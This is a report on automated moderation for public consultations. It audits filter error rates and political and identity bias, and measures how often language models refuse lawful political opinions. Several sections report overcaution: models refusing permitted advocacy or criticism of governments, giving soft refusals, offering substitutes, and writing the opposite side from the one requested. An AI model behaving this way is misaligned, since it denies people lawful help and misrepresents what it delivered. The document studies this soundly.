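In 2023 Small and colleagues, most of whom worked for the Computational Democracy Project, concluded that moderators should remove only abusive content. They wanted the software that selects statements for each participant to handle repetitive and irrelevant ones, partly by treating "pass" votes as a sign of little interest. The project's online guide still recommends rejecting duplicates and statements that combine ideas. Hosts may prefer this older advice. In his slides, Simon Wright, a New Zealander who has worked with Polis, lists huge numbers of nonsensical, off-topic and similar statements as a barrier to participation when nobody moderates.

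The best evidence that moderators mostly remove irrelevant material comes from votes. *It Takes Three to Converse* found that participants had voted "pass" on rejected statements significantly more often than "disagree". If moderators had mainly been removing unpopular opinions, one would expect more "disagree" votes. But this evidence covers only statements that people could vote on before the host rejected them, and under strict moderation a statement rejected at the outset gets no votes. A "pass" is also ambiguous. As nodescription points out, people use it when they reject a statement's premise or find its language too strong, and a statement that challenges the host's question is likely to provoke both reactions.

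### Language models as moderators

Small and colleagues also considered giving some of this work to a language model. Their 2023 experiments with Claude covered tasks such as sorting statements by topic, summarising them and predicting votes. They discussed moderation but did not test it. They proposed that a model hold possibly toxic statements for human review and let everything else go straight to the participants. New ideas would then appear faster than under strict moderation, with less risk than under the permissive setting.

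One of their experiments suggests a danger in going further. They had Claude vote on every statement from Bowling Green's 2018 consultation and compared its vote probabilities with those of the two opinion groups Polis had found. Claude's votes were significantly closer to those of the more socially progressive group. Voting is a different task from moderating, and that version of Claude is long out of date. Still, if a model leans towards one side, a host should check whether it is also more likely to flag the other side's statements as objectionable. Wright's slides list moderation recommendations from a language model as a feature for a version after Polis 2.0.

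Bhatia and Sukthankar tested Mixtral, an open-weight model, as a moderator on the Bowling Green and New Zealand statements in the table. They gave it instructions based on Polis's guidelines and compared its decisions with those of the human moderators. In the simplest version, the model labelled each statement "accept", "reject" or "unsure". Other versions used seven labels, including separate ones for spam, irrelevance and complexity, or made the model write out its reasoning first.

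The simplest version did best, with an average F1 score of 0.24. This score runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if the model finds most of the statements that moderators rejected and flags few others. Mixtral wrongly flagged 6% of the statements that moderators had accepted, a rate that Bhatia and Sukthankar consider low enough for the model to assist a human.

That 6% looks less reassuring given how few rejections the model got right. The published scores for Bowling Green imply that it flagged only about 50 of the 289 statements that moderators rejected, and about 36 of the 607 they accepted. Roughly two in five of its flags were therefore mistakes by the moderators' standard. Results also varied by subject. In the New Zealand conversation about fresh water, the simplest version wrongly flagged 10% of accepted statements, and a version with two extra reasoning steps flagged 27%.

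Mixtral was bad at finding duplicates because it judged each statement separately. Comparing them all took more memory than the researchers had. Current models can read far more text at once. Bhatia and Sukthankar suggested a less demanding method: converting statements into embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning) and looking for near-identical ones. But Small and colleagues had found that a statement and its opposite get almost the same embedding. A filter built this way could reject "Don't house refugees in the school" as a duplicate of "House refugees in the school".

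A more accurate model would still reproduce the moderators' judgement, because the experiment treats every human decision as correct. If a moderator in Bowling Green deleted a reasonable statement because it challenged the question, a model that also deleted it would score higher.

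## How often do automatic filters remove legitimate contributions?

Mixtral wrongly flagged 6% of the Polis statements that moderators had accepted, which is fairly low for an automatic filter. In *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025), five commercial filters wrongly flagged between 1% and 77% of the harmless texts, depending on the product and the kind of text. But a city can't work out from an error rate alone how many legitimate contributions it will lose for each harmful one it removes, because that also depends on how many harmful contributions arrive.

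### From a text to a decision

A moderation classifier is a program trained on comments that people have labeled harmful or acceptable. Its developers adjust it until its output matches those labels as closely as possible. It then gives each new comment a score between 0 and 1, which estimates how likely the comment is to be harmful. The score does not measure how severe the harm would be, so a comment full of swear words can score 0.9 while a polite threat scores 0.2.

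A filter removes a comment when its score reaches a threshold that someone has set. If "Another bloody stupid waste of our money" scores 0.7, a threshold of 0.6 would remove it and a threshold of 0.8 would keep it. A lower threshold catches more harm but also removes more legitimate contributions. Some vendors set a threshold themselves and explain little about it. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) had to infer from the results that OpenAI's moderation service flagged text at about 0.40 and the French company Mistral's at about 0.63.

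A filter that ranks texts well can still make many errors if its threshold is badly set. Hartmann and colleagues tested Google's Perspective API on ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written sentences in which much of the hate is only implied. Perspective scored a randomly chosen hateful sentence higher than a randomly chosen harmless one about 83% of the time. Yet at the threshold used in the test, it missed 75% of the hateful sentences, while wrongly flagging only 1.2% of the harmless ones.

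Perspective and similar scorers use a fixed definition of toxicity, set by the labels in their training data. A host can move the threshold but can't make an exception for swearing about the budget. A large language model can process a written policy along with the comment and return a decision and a reason, so a host can change the rule by rewriting it. Specialised guardrail models, such as Meta's Llama Guard, are language models trained further to check text against a list of harms.

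Models don't always follow a written policy. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) asked four current Chinese language models to identify hate speech, first with a short instruction and then with a full definition added. The definition listed sex as a protected characteristic, but two of the models still missed hostile statements about women more often than identically worded statements about other groups. The definition didn't list immigration status, and one model cited this omission when it stopped flagging 13 hostile statements about immigrants that it had flagged under the short instruction.

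A host also can't rely on a language model's confidence ratings to identify its mistakes. One of the four models assigned at least 90% confidence to 84% of its mistakes. If a host sent only low-confidence cases to a human reviewer, the reviewer would never see most of that model's errors.

Many hosts will soon have to choose a new filter. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says Perspective, which handled 500 million requests a day in 2021, will shut down after 31 December 2026. Jigsaw stopped accepting new requests for access after February and won't help users move to another service. On the support forum of Discourse, a program for running web forums, people who ask about a replacement are advised to use a general language model with automation rules. A host that follows this advice can't assume error rates measured on Perspective will apply to its new filter.

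### Why most removals can be wrong

Suppose a consultation receives 10,000 contributions, of which 200 are harmful. The filter catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, and the host removes everything the filter flags.

| | Received | Removed | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 200 | 180 | 20 |
| Legitimate | 9,800 | 490 | 9,310 |
| Total | 10,000 | 670 | 9,330 |

Only 180 of the 670 removals, or about 27%, are correct. Legitimate contributions outnumber harmful ones by 49 to 1, so wrongly removing 5% of them produces more removals than correctly removing 90% of the harmful ones. The vendor could still truthfully advertise 95% accuracy, because the filter classifies 9,490 of the 10,000 contributions correctly, but a filter that never removed anything would be 98% accurate.

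The result depends heavily on the share of contributions that are harmful (the base rate). If it were 7.8%, the share of intolerant comments in Rossini's Brazilian sample, about 60% of the same filter's removals would be correct. At a base rate of 2%, at least half of its removals would be correct only if it wrongly flagged no more than 1.8% of legitimate contributions.

Now suppose that 800 of the 9,800 legitimate contributions come from one camp, such as residents who oppose housing refugees in the empty school, and that the filter wrongly flags and removes 120 of these, or 15%. It does the same to 370 of the other 9,000, or about 4%. The overall false-positive rate is still 5%, so a host that looks only at that figure will not notice that one camp is losing legitimate contributions at more than three times the rate of everyone else.

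A spot check could also easily mislead the host. In a random sample of 100 removals, about 73 would be mistakes, and about 18 of those would come from the camp, so a reviewer might conclude that the filter mostly harms other people. To see the problem, she would have to know that the camp wrote only 8% of the legitimate contributions but almost a quarter of those wrongly removed.

### What audits of commercial filters found

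Hartmann and colleagues sent about five million queries to services from Amazon, Google, Jigsaw, Microsoft and OpenAI between March and August 2024. They used four collections of labelled text, each with equal numbers of hateful and harmless items. This balance makes filters easier to compare, but makes their flags look much more reliable than they would be in a consultation. The table applies the error rates from one collection, long reader comments known as Civil Comments, to the imaginary consultation with 200 harmful contributions in 10,000.

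| Service | Harmless comments wrongly flagged | Harmful comments caught | Correct removals in the imaginary consultation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective API | 3.3% | 79.1% | 158 of 482 (33%) |
| Amazon Comprehend | 7.5% | 91.9% | 184 of 919 (20%) |
| OpenAI | 17.1% | 74.4% | 149 of 1,825 (8%) |
| Microsoft | 20.4% | 71.9% | 144 of 2,143 (7%) |
| Google Natural Language | 58.4% | 98.2% | 196 of 5,920 (3%) |

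About 96% of Perspective's flags were correct in the balanced collection, but at the same error rates, only a third would be correct in the hypothetical consultation.

Even these figures may understate the filters' error rates, because for this test Hartmann and colleagues kept only comments whose annotators had all agreed on the label. On HateXplain, a collection of short posts, every service wrongly flagged at least 41% of the harmless ones. The services also missed between 33% and 75% of the hateful sentences in ToxiGen. Vendors have had two years to change these products, so the ranking may no longer be reliable, but the differences between services are a good reason for a host to test a filter before buying it.

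Newer language models do much better on at least one standard test, HateCheck, a set of 3,728 short sentences. All four models in Wang and Song's audit scored above 95% on it, with hateful and harmless sentences weighted equally. These scores may overstate how well the models would handle residents' contributions, which are less tidy than test sentences, and developers may have trained on HateCheck, which has been public since 2021. Even so, if 2% of contributions were harmful, a model that caught 95% of them and wrongly flagged only 5% of legitimate ones would be right in just 28% of its removals.

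Average rates also hide differences between groups. *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation* (Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues, 2024) tested five systems on more than 560,000 texts, from online comments to film plots, and tagged those that concerned any of nine identity groups. For systems that return a yes or no, the study compared each group's false-positive rate with the overall rate. In the online comments, OpenAI's filter wrongly flagged text about non-Christian religions at 2.2 times its overall rate, and Llama Guard wrongly flagged text about white people at 2.3 times its overall rate. Both had overall rates of about 20%. Llama Guard's largest gap was for text about white people, so a host that checked only for errors affecting minority groups would have missed it.

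These comparisons can't show whether a filter reacts to the group or to other features of the text, because people write different things about different groups. Wang and Song tested this with 421 sentence templates in which they changed only the group's name, and the gaps in false positives mostly disappeared. One model had wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless statements about Black people and at most 3.6% for any other group, but 8 of those 13 errors involved reclaimed slurs, which are insults that members of a group use among themselves. Developers need to know the cause of such errors to fix the model, but the effect on a Black resident whose statement is removed is the same whatever the cause.

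### When filters disagree

Whether a contribution is removed can depend on which filter the host chose. Fasching and Lelkes combined 125 groups with standard hostile, neutral and friendly phrases to make more than 1.3 million sentences, then ran them through seven systems. Seventeen of the groups were defined by ideology, and the rest by race, religion, occupation and other traits. For identical hostile sentences about "woke people", the average score ranged from 0.417 on OpenAI's moderation service to 0.943 on Mistral's. For hostile sentences about Christians, it ranged from 0.588 to 0.970.

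Some disagreements concerned positive sentences. Mistral's service gave positive statements about "alt-right members" an average score of 0.957, while GPT-4o gave them 0.000. Fasching and Lelkes infer that scores from Mistral's service, like Perspective's, depend partly on who a sentence is about, while OpenAI's depend more on what is said about them. A resident who defended an unpopular political group without insulting anyone could therefore have her contribution removed on one platform but not on another.

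The systems also gave hostile sentences about ideological groups lower scores (0.557 on average) than the same sentences about races (0.786) or sexual orientations (0.822). The original labels in Herrmann and colleagues' meme collection had a similar gap between racist and politically intolerant memes.

Switching to language models doesn't end the disagreement. *xList-Hate* (2026) notes that different models often make very different decisions about the same content, so they don't apply a single stable definition of hate speech. Two hosts could publish the same code of conduct but remove different contributions because they use different models to enforce it.

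### What happens to political opinions

Several audits found political text among the filters' mistakes. For each system that gives a yes-or-no answer, Proebsting and colleagues read 50 online comments it had wrongly flagged. Political comments made up 42 of the 50 for OpenAI's filter, 35 for Anthropic's Claude with a moderation prompt, and 26 for Llama Guard. This is probably partly because people often discuss politics in online comments. That can't be the full explanation, because Perspective mostly reacted to bad language, and only 6 of 50 harmless comments with high Perspective scores were political.

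Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, examined three guardrail models, from Meta, Alibaba and an academic project. The researchers asked two linguistics students whether they would remove each of 500 sentences from a collection of web text. The students would have kept 91.3% of what the guardrails flagged. A host shouldn't expect the same rate, because the researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the guardrails disagreed. The students wanted to keep 54 sentences because these expressed a political viewpoint. One of these sentences accused the Democrats of using asylum as a cover for bringing in voters. All three guardrails had marked it unsafe, and one student objected that removing it would mean losing a political point of view.

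Alibaba's model, Qwen3Guard, has a category for "politically sensitive" text. That category accounted for 23% of the model's unsafe verdicts on sentences that none of four older filters had flagged. *TWGuard* (2026) reports that Qwen3Guard wrongly flagged 3.9% of the harmless prompts in a Taiwanese test set, and that 18 of these 21 errors involved politics. One of the wrongly flagged prompts asked for a neutral analysis of the war in Ukraine in the voice of Taiwan's president. The rate could be far higher in a consultation, where nearly every contribution is political.

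Filters from American companies also flag some political topics more than others, and this can change over time. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) describes repeated tests in which OpenAI's moderation service flagged topics sensitive in China more often than any other category. Individual models also changed how they moderated the same category over time. There was too little evidence to link these changes to outside pressure, but a filter that a host tests only once may behave differently months later.

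Instructions can also introduce a political leaning. In *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025) had models classify content while playing characters with different ideologies. Overall accuracy barely changed, but the characters differed across the political spectrum in how readily they labelled content harmful. Characters with similar politics agreed more with each other and less with the other side, especially in larger models. A host that tells its model to moderate "as a progressive city" could therefore change whose contributions are removed without seeing any drop in accuracy.

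None of these audits compared opposing positions in matched wording, such as "Refugees deserve these flats more than local people do" and "Local people deserve these flats more than refugees do". Fasching and Lelkes varied the group under attack, Civelli and colleagues varied the judge, and the study of Irish and American abortion tweets used real tweets rather than matched pairs. The evidence therefore shows that filters often remove harmless political text, but not that they generally favour the left or the right.

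### Why filters make these mistakes

Many filters treat the name of a group as a sign of hate. To find out which words were responsible, Hartmann and colleagues hid individual words in wrongly flagged texts and measured how the score changed. For OpenAI's filter, the words that contributed most on the ToxiGen dataset included "gay", "muslim" and "christians". Training data can easily cause this problem. In the HateXplain dataset, 85% of the sentences containing a selected set of neutral words for minority groups were labeled as hate, so a program trained on such text will learn to use the words themselves as evidence of hate.

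They also swapped words for majority and minority groups in otherwise identical sentences. Using "gay" raised the score by an average of 0.24, enough to push many harmless sentences over a threshold. In the consultation about the school, this could hurt supporters of refugees more than their opponents. A filter might block "Muslim families need these flats as much as anyone" but would probably allow "House the people on the waiting list first", which names no minority group.

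The kind of false positive depends on which group a text mentions. Proebsting and colleagues found that filters were more likely to flag harmless text about disability as self-harm, and harmless text about gay or straight people as sexual. Developers can reduce these errors through training. OpenAI had trained its filter on sentences that differ only in the identity word, and on a test of that kind it made almost no false positives for most groups. But its false-positive rate for LGBT terms was 3.6 times its overall rate.

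Dialect can change a decision even when the meaning stays the same. Four language models reversed some of their hate-speech decisions when experiments in *Who Speaks Matters* (2024) added explicit signs of the speaker's ethnicity, or implicit ones such as dialect, to English sentences. The published version (Malik, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) reports that reversals were more common for some ethnicities than others, and that larger models were more robust. *Power Echoes* (2026) cites research in which the same content often got a higher toxicity score in German than in other languages, so a host that applies one threshold to a multilingual consultation may treat its language groups unequally.

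Filters also flag statements that only report or oppose an insult. One of the models in Wang and Song's audit wrongly flagged 27 of 173 sentences that quoted hate speech to challenge it. Its explanations show that it detected the quotation marks but flagged the sentences for the quoted words anyway. A neighbour who quoted the slur from the bus to condemn it could have his statement removed in the same way.

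Some apparent mistakes are disagreements about what counts as harmful. In Wang and Song's audit, all four models marked "You are human garbage." as hate speech. This is an error under HateCheck's labels because the sentence attacks no protected group, but a host that forbids personal insults would want it flagged. People also disagree with each other. The two students in Stranisci and colleagues' audit gave the same answer 85% of the time, which is only moderately better than chance because most of their answers were "keep". When Hartmann and colleagues read a sample of 928 supposed false positives, they judged some to be hateful after all, from 2% for Microsoft to 13% for Perspective. A false-positive rate is therefore of little use to a host who doesn't know whose definition the labels follow and whether it matches the code of conduct.

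Missing context causes errors that better labels could not fix. A filter that receives only "Send them back, they're a disgrace" lacks the information to distinguish whether the resident means asylum seekers or the architect's drawings. For between 9% and 17% of the false positives, depending on the service, Hartmann and colleagues either were unsure whether the text was hateful, needed more context, or could not identify what had caused the error.

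Context can also help a filter catch harm it would otherwise miss. Das, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Mod-Guide*, worked with 22 Hindu and Chakma people in Bangladesh, who collected 132 examples of insensitive speech about their communities and explained why each one hurt. GPT-4 gave more accurate feedback on such remarks, many of which contain no rude words, when it had access to these explanations. Adding local knowledge to a host's filter should therefore restore some contributions and remove others.

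## How often do language models refuse contested opinions?

A language model may refuse to translate, polish or summarise a contribution that has passed the filters. In tests from 2025 and 2026, some models fulfilled every lawful request for political argument or criticism, while others refused more than half of the requests on certain subjects. The refusal rate depended on the model and its version, the kind of text requested and, in one study, which country's government the user wanted to criticise. Some models also wrote the opposite of what the user had requested, and such responses may not be counted as refusals.

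### What developers say they want

The largest developers say they want their models to engage with contested opinions. Since February 2025, OpenAI's guidelines for model behavior, the Model Spec, have instructed its models to treat no topic as off limits, apart from a list of restricted content, and to argue from any point on the spectrum of opinion if the user asks. The Model Spec prohibits content designed to manipulate the political views of particular people or groups. Under the January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude, the model should give balanced information on contested questions and, by default, not share its own opinions on them. It should also be able to make the strongest case for a position it doesn't hold.

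A deliberation tool doesn't need a model with its own opinion about refugee housing, but it is less useful if the model won help a resident explain hers. Some of the studies below measure both how often models decline to give an opinion and how often they refuse to help users express one, and the two rates can differ widely.

Anthropic tests Claude with pairs of requests from opposing sides of a dispute and has published the test. It also gives Claude even-handedness instructions at the start of every conversation on its own website. Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* that customers who connect their software directly to the model don't get these instructions unless they add them. Claude may therefore behave differently in a city's consultation platform than it did when the city's staff tried it on the website.

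Usage policies, which set out what customers may not do with a model, are vaguer. Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and colleagues (2025), from the think tank The Future of Free Speech, read the policies of eight developers. Seven restricted hateful content, but only Mistral AI's gave a definite list of protected traits, and none clearly explained what harm the rule should prevent. DeepSeek banned "offensive" and "vulgar" content, which would cover the resident's comment that the school plan was a bloody stupid waste of money. Rules this vague would do poorly on the legality part of the human rights test. A developer can therefore promise openness in one document and keep a vague ban in another, and only testing shows how the model behaves.

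### How researchers measure overrefusal

Overrefusal happens when a model refuses a request that its own rules, or a stated standard of harm, would allow. Early benchmarks tested for it with harmless questions that resemble harmful ones. XSTest (2023) has 250 of them, such as how to kill (stop) a Python process. Llama 2 fully refused 38% and partly refused another 22%. OR-Bench (2024) has 80,000 such prompts, generated with language models. Both benchmarks detect models that refuse because of alarming words, but they reveal little about how models handle political opinions, because questions like the Python one are not politically contested.

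Paired tests, which ask a model to write a post for each side of an issue, suit politics better because evaluators don't first have to decide whether a post for or against housing refugees in a school is harmful. But a model that refuses to write either post treats both sides equally while helping neither, so paired tests should also measure how often the model refuses.

Soft refusals are the hardest to count, because researchers have to decide when an evasive answer stops counting as help. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues counted an answer as a refusal if it contradicted the request, but not if it fulfilled the request and added counterarguments. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, published in July 2026, also counts satirical poems that don't criticise their target, and answers that give both sides when the user has demanded a yes or a no. The same model could therefore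 get a different score in each study even if its behaviour didn't change.

### Arguments and Facebook posts

Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues sent the same 64 prompts to each of eight models between 26 August and 10 September 2025, for a total of 512 requests. The prompts were lawful but controversial, covering subjects such as transgender athletes in women's sport, blame for the war in Ukraine, and whether COVID-19 leaked from a laboratory. The user asked what arguments people give for a position in 24 prompts, and asked for a Facebook post promoting one in the other 40.

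| Model | Arguments refused | Facebook posts refused | All prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-A22B (Alibaba) | 25% | 60% | 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 0% | 42% | 27% |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 0% | 32% | 20% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (DeepSeek) | 21% | 20% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | 0% | 15% | 9% |
| Llama 4 (Meta) | 0% | 7% | 5% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 (Mistral AI) | 0% | 7% | 5% |
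| Grok 4 (xAI) | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The percentages correspond to 85 refusals among the 512 answers, and 74 of those refusals concerned Facebook posts. Six models never refused to list arguments. The Alibaba and DeepSeek models refused to do so only on subjects sensitive in China, such as Taiwan and the treatment of Uyghurs.

A list of arguments and a finished post have much the same content, but a developer might defend this gap because the list informs one reader, while the post can go straight onto a social network, and somebody running fake accounts would want hundreds of them. However, a resident who wants help with a statement for her city's consultation is also asking for advocacy. On this evidence, Claude Sonnet 4 would very probably have explained why some people oppose housing refugees in the school, but might have declined to help an opponent make that case.

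Refusals had fallen since February 2024, when the same team ran a smaller test. Anthropic's rate fell from 64% to 27%, Google's from 54% to 9% and OpenAI's from 29% to 20%. The team added prompts between the two tests, which may explain part of the change. Each model also received each prompt only once, and one Facebook post moves a model's score for posts by 2.5 percentage points. The gap between Llama 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash is three posts.

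### Posts that argue the other side

In a companion chapter to the report by Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues, Kevin Greene and Jacob Shapiro of Princeton University looked for soft refusals. They took 50 June 2025 headlines from popular news sites across the political spectrum and had language models turn them into 264 opinion questions. They then asked GPT-4o, Grok 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 to answer each question once with a yes and once with a no, and to write a social media post for each side.

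None of the four models refused any request, but some argued the opposite side, which a search for apologies or error messages would have missed. When asked for a post arguing "no", GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3 argued "yes" 22% of the time. When asked to argue "yes", they argued "no" in 11% and 13% of posts. Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash switched sides in no more than 6% of posts.

One question was whether suspending a professor for online comments about Gaza would infringe academic freedom. When the researchers asked GPT-4o for a post arguing that it wouldn't, the model wrote about the danger of silencing educators. It argued the opposite side in four of the five "no" posts about free speech. A resident would presumably notice if the model defended the view she opposes, but a host who had it draft several hundred seed statements, half for each side, might miss the reversals.

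Some of these reversals look more like mistakes than guardrails. GPT-4o also reversed a post claiming that drug arrests in Bali would affect tourism, which is not a taboo opinion. The prompts bundled several questions together and told the model not to repeat the question in the post, so it could easily defend the wrong answer by mistake. Labelling errors probably explain less, because GPT-4o's labels matched human coders' labels 89% of the time, and the same method found few reversals when the models simply answered the questions.

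### Criticism of governments

Meta's Oversight Board tested ten models in March 2026. It gave each model seven requests about each of four targets (a named leader, an office, an institution and the government as a whole) in ten jurisdictions, and repeated each request five times. Excluding 476 technical failures, it collected 13,524 answers. Only two of the seven requests asked for criticism (a protest flyer and a satirical poem), so the main finding is based on about 4,000 answers.

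Five of the jurisdictions (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) actively punish criticism of the authorities. The other five (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US) have no laws against it or rarely enforce them. Models refused 34% of requests to criticise the restrictive governments and 14% of requests to criticise the permissive ones. The requests came from an internet address in Australia, where the requested flyers and poems would have been legal.

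| Model | Refused, permissive governments | Refused, restrictive governments |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |

The overall averages imply that the remaining two models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 mini, together refused roughly 45% of requests about permissive governments and 65% of those about restrictive ones. Without these two, the rate for permissive governments would have been about 6%. GPT-5.2 would pass a paired test because it treated both groups of governments alike, but it still refused nearly a quarter of the requests.

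Developers' own figures can be quite different. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues quote Meta's statement that Llama 4 refuses fewer than 2% of requests on debated political and social topics. In the Board's test, Llama 4 Maverick stayed below that rate for the permissive governments but far exceeded it for the others.

The models' explanations for refusing did not reliably show which requests they would refuse. Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a flyer against Xi Jinping, and one of its refusals ruled out protest flyers about any political leader. But it wrote all five flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles. A host who concluded from that refusal that the model avoids named politicians would be wrong.

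The study can't determine why the gap exists. It might come from the training data, later tuning, or deliberate restrictions. The five restrictive governments also differ from the other five in more than their speech laws. Taiwan permits criticism of its government, yet it had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten, with the two Claude models showing the largest excess. Some models may be reacting to how sensitive a subject seems, regardless of what local law allows.

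When asked for their own opinion of a government, models refused 41% of the time for both groups, but the content of their answers differed. They were more likely to say there were no good reasons to protest against a restrictive government. Of these 232 answers, 133 included reasoning that mentioned risk. Protest may well be dangerous in Saudi Arabia, but the danger doesn't determine whether Saudis have good reasons to protest.

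The finding could affect the people the school consultation is about. To explain why she fled, an asylum seeker from Cambodia or Saudi Arabia has to criticise her government. The Board tested flyers and poems rather than personal testimony, and models refused flyers more often than poems, so they might refuse her request less often. But the Board switched off the cloud providers' additional safety filters and told every model to follow instructions exactly, so a city that leaves the filters on could see more refusals.

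### Even-handedness in 2026 models

Phan and colleagues tested newer models with Anthropic's published set of paired requests. The test measures whether a model treats the two sides of a dispute comparably, how often it refuses, and how often it adds counterarguments or hedges when the user wants only one side.

| Model | Treated both sides comparably | Refused | Added opposing views |
|---|---|---|---|
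| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91% | 8% | 37% |
| GPT-5.5 | 90% | 1% | 37% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90% | 3% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 82% | 7% | 27% |
| Grok 4.3 | 53% | 10% | 30% |

Grok 4.3, in the last row, refused more often than any other model in the table and treated opposing requests comparably only about half the time. In earlier tests, Grok 4 refused none of the 64 controversial prompts in 2025, and Grok 4 Fast refused no request for political criticism in March 2026. The tests differ, so the model may not account for all of the change, but knowing who developed a model is clearly not enough to predict how often it will refuse.

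Phan and colleagues also built a test that measures more than refusals. The model has to praise and condemn both members of 50 pairs, such as socialism and capitalism, or gun control and Second Amendment rights, in five wordings. A sentiment score falls when the tone or framing of the two answers differs, and a helpfulness score falls when answers hedge, evade or refuse. GPT-5.5 almost never refused in Anthropic's test but scored only 38% for sentiment and 76% for helpfulness in this one. Asked to criticise Christianity, it produced a long catalogue of harms. The same request about Islam produced a statement that it couldn't help with a blanket attack on any religion, followed by a milder critique of particular laws and movements.

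Some of the pairs are poorly matched. One pairs systemic racism, as the left-wing topic, with rugged individualism, as the right-wing topic, and the test includes requests to argue that each is good. A model that praised rugged individualism but refused to praise systemic racism would lose points, though few people on the left would object. Scores on this test are therefore better for comparing models than for judging how biased any one of them is.

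Helpfulness also varied between releases from the same company. OpenAI's score fell from 87% for GPT-5 to 51% for GPT-5.2, then rose to 76% for GPT-5.5. Anthropic's rose from 24% for Claude 3 Opus to 64% for Claude Opus 4.7. If a vendor updates the model during a consultation, residents who use it after the update may get worse help than those who used it before.

### Training a model to treat both sides alike

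Phan and colleagues then tried to train the bias out of Qwen3-14B, a small open-weight model. They used reinforcement learning, which scores a model's answers and gradually shifts the model towards the kind that score well. They took the topics from Wikipedia's list of controversial issues, keeping about 500 with a left-right divide in Western politics.

Half of the 1,000 training prompts told the model to explain how good or how bad some left-wing or right-wing position was. Another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, graded these answers for helpfulness and gave refusals and heavy hedging the lowest scores. The other half were open requests to "tell me about" a topic. For each topic, Gemini had already written one answer with a subtle left-wing slant and one with a subtle right-wing slant, and it judged where the new answer fell between them. An answer in the middle earned 4 points, and one at either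 extreme earned 1. The system multiplied this score by 3 if the answer was helpful, by 1 if it was noncommittal, and by 0 if it was useless.

A balanced and helpful answer therefore earned 12 points, a balanced but evasive one 4, and a helpful but heavily slanted one 3. Combining the two goals in one score matters because a model can look balanced by hedging everything or look helpful by arguing for whichever side the user names.

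After training, Qwen3-14B treated both sides comparably in 98% of Anthropic's pairs, up from 82%, and its refusals fell from 4% to zero. On the team's own test, its helpfulness score rose from 52% to 95% and its sentiment score from 21% to 62%, higher than any commercial model tested. Language models did all the grading, but the trained model also had the best average under three other judges.

Instructing a model to be fair did much less. With the even-handedness instructions from Anthropic's website, Claude Opus 4.7's sentiment score rose from 39% to 51%, but its helpfulness score fell from 64% to 52% because many fully helpful answers became only partly helpful. A city that tells its drafting assistant to "stay neutral" could unknowingly cause a similar drop in helpfulness, which would probably affect residents with the strongest opinions most.

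It is unclear how well the training would suit a deliberation tool, because it treats balance as the midpoint between the American left and right as Gemini portrays them. The argument over the school may have four sides, or two that don't match any party.

### When the prompt already contains the arguments

In most of these tests, the model gets only a topic. Deliberation tools usually also supply text, which can change a model's behaviour completely. In *MILLSTONE*, Triedman and Shmatikov (2025) asked models to choose between two positions on each of 107 American controversies from Encyclopaedia Britannica's ProCon website, first without any arguments and then with arguments from one or both sides in the prompt.

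When the prompt contained no arguments, Claude Opus 4 declined to choose in more than 30% of its answers on 19 of the issues. The rate reached 83% for gun control and 74% for slavery reparations. The other models declined 0.2% of the time on average. Claude stopped declining when the prompt included arguments, even if both sides had the same number.

Triedman and Shmatikov suspect that Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4 not to state political views. If so, the model may have treated a bare question as a request for its opinion and a question with arguments attached as a request to assess a text. This would be encouraging for hosts, because a model that avoids discussing gun control in conversation might sort and summarise residents' statements about it without difficulty.

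But Claude Opus 4 had also started taking sides on gun control, something its earlier refusals had prevented. A small change in the text a model saw could decide which side it took. Llama 3.1 405B judged the Affordable Care Act, a health insurance law, unfavourably every time it saw only arguments against the law, but 7% of the time when it also saw a single argument in favour. A host who asks a model to pick the stronger of two positions will get an answer, but that answer may depend on which residents wrote in.

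### Refusals without an apology

Developers have been moving away from flat refusals. With GPT-5, OpenAI introduced "safe completions", which aim to give users whatever help is safe. That is better for someone with a medical question, but in a public consultation a partial answer can be worse than a refusal, because it makes the missing material harder to notice.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, classified how 16 models respond to harmful requests. They recorded whether each answer complied fully, partly or not at all, what reason the model gave for refusing, and how it worded the refusal. The requests concerned harms such as violent crime, so the refusal rates don't show how often models refuse contested opinions. The findings on wording are still useful for identifying refusals in a database. OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologised in more than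 90% of their refusals, but those from early 2026 did so in 4% or fewer, so a script that searches for "I'm sorry" would miss nearly all of the newer models' refusals.

Nine in ten refusals contained an explicit phrase such as "I can't", so a better script would find most of them by searching for such phrases. But 39% offered something else in place of what the user wanted, and a program that only checks for an empty field would accept the substitute. Models gave an ethical reason in 70% of refusals, which implies that the user did something wrong by asking. If a model refused a lawful opinion about refugee housing on ethical grounds, the resident might conclude that the city disapproved of her.

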